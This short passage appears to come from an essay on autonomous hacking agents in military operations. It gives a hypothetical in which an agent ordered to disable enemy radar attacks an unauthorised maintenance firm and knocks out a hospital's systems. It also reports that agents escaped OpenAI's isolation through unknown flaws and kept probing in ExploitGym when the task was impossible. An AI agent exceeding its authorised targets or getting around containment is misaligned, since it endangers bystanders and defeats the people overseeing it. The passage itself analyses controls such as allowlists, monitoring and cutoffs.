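Suppose a unit orders such an agent to shut down the computers behind an enemy radar. The agent cannot get in directly, so it attacks a maintenance company that serves both the radar and a hospital, and the hospital's systems fail too. The commander permitted an attack on the radar and may have judged it proportionate, but nobody permitted an attack on the maintenance company or weighed the danger to the hospital's patients.

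The unit could try to prevent this by letting the agent access only systems on an approved list. OpenAI's isolation was meant to work in a similar way, but the agents got around it by finding unknown flaws. The unit would therefore also need separate monitoring and a way to cut the agent off quickly. It would help if the agent could report that it had failed and stop. Arkin's governor could always hold fire, whereas the agents in ExploitGym responded to an impossible task by continuing to look for another way in.
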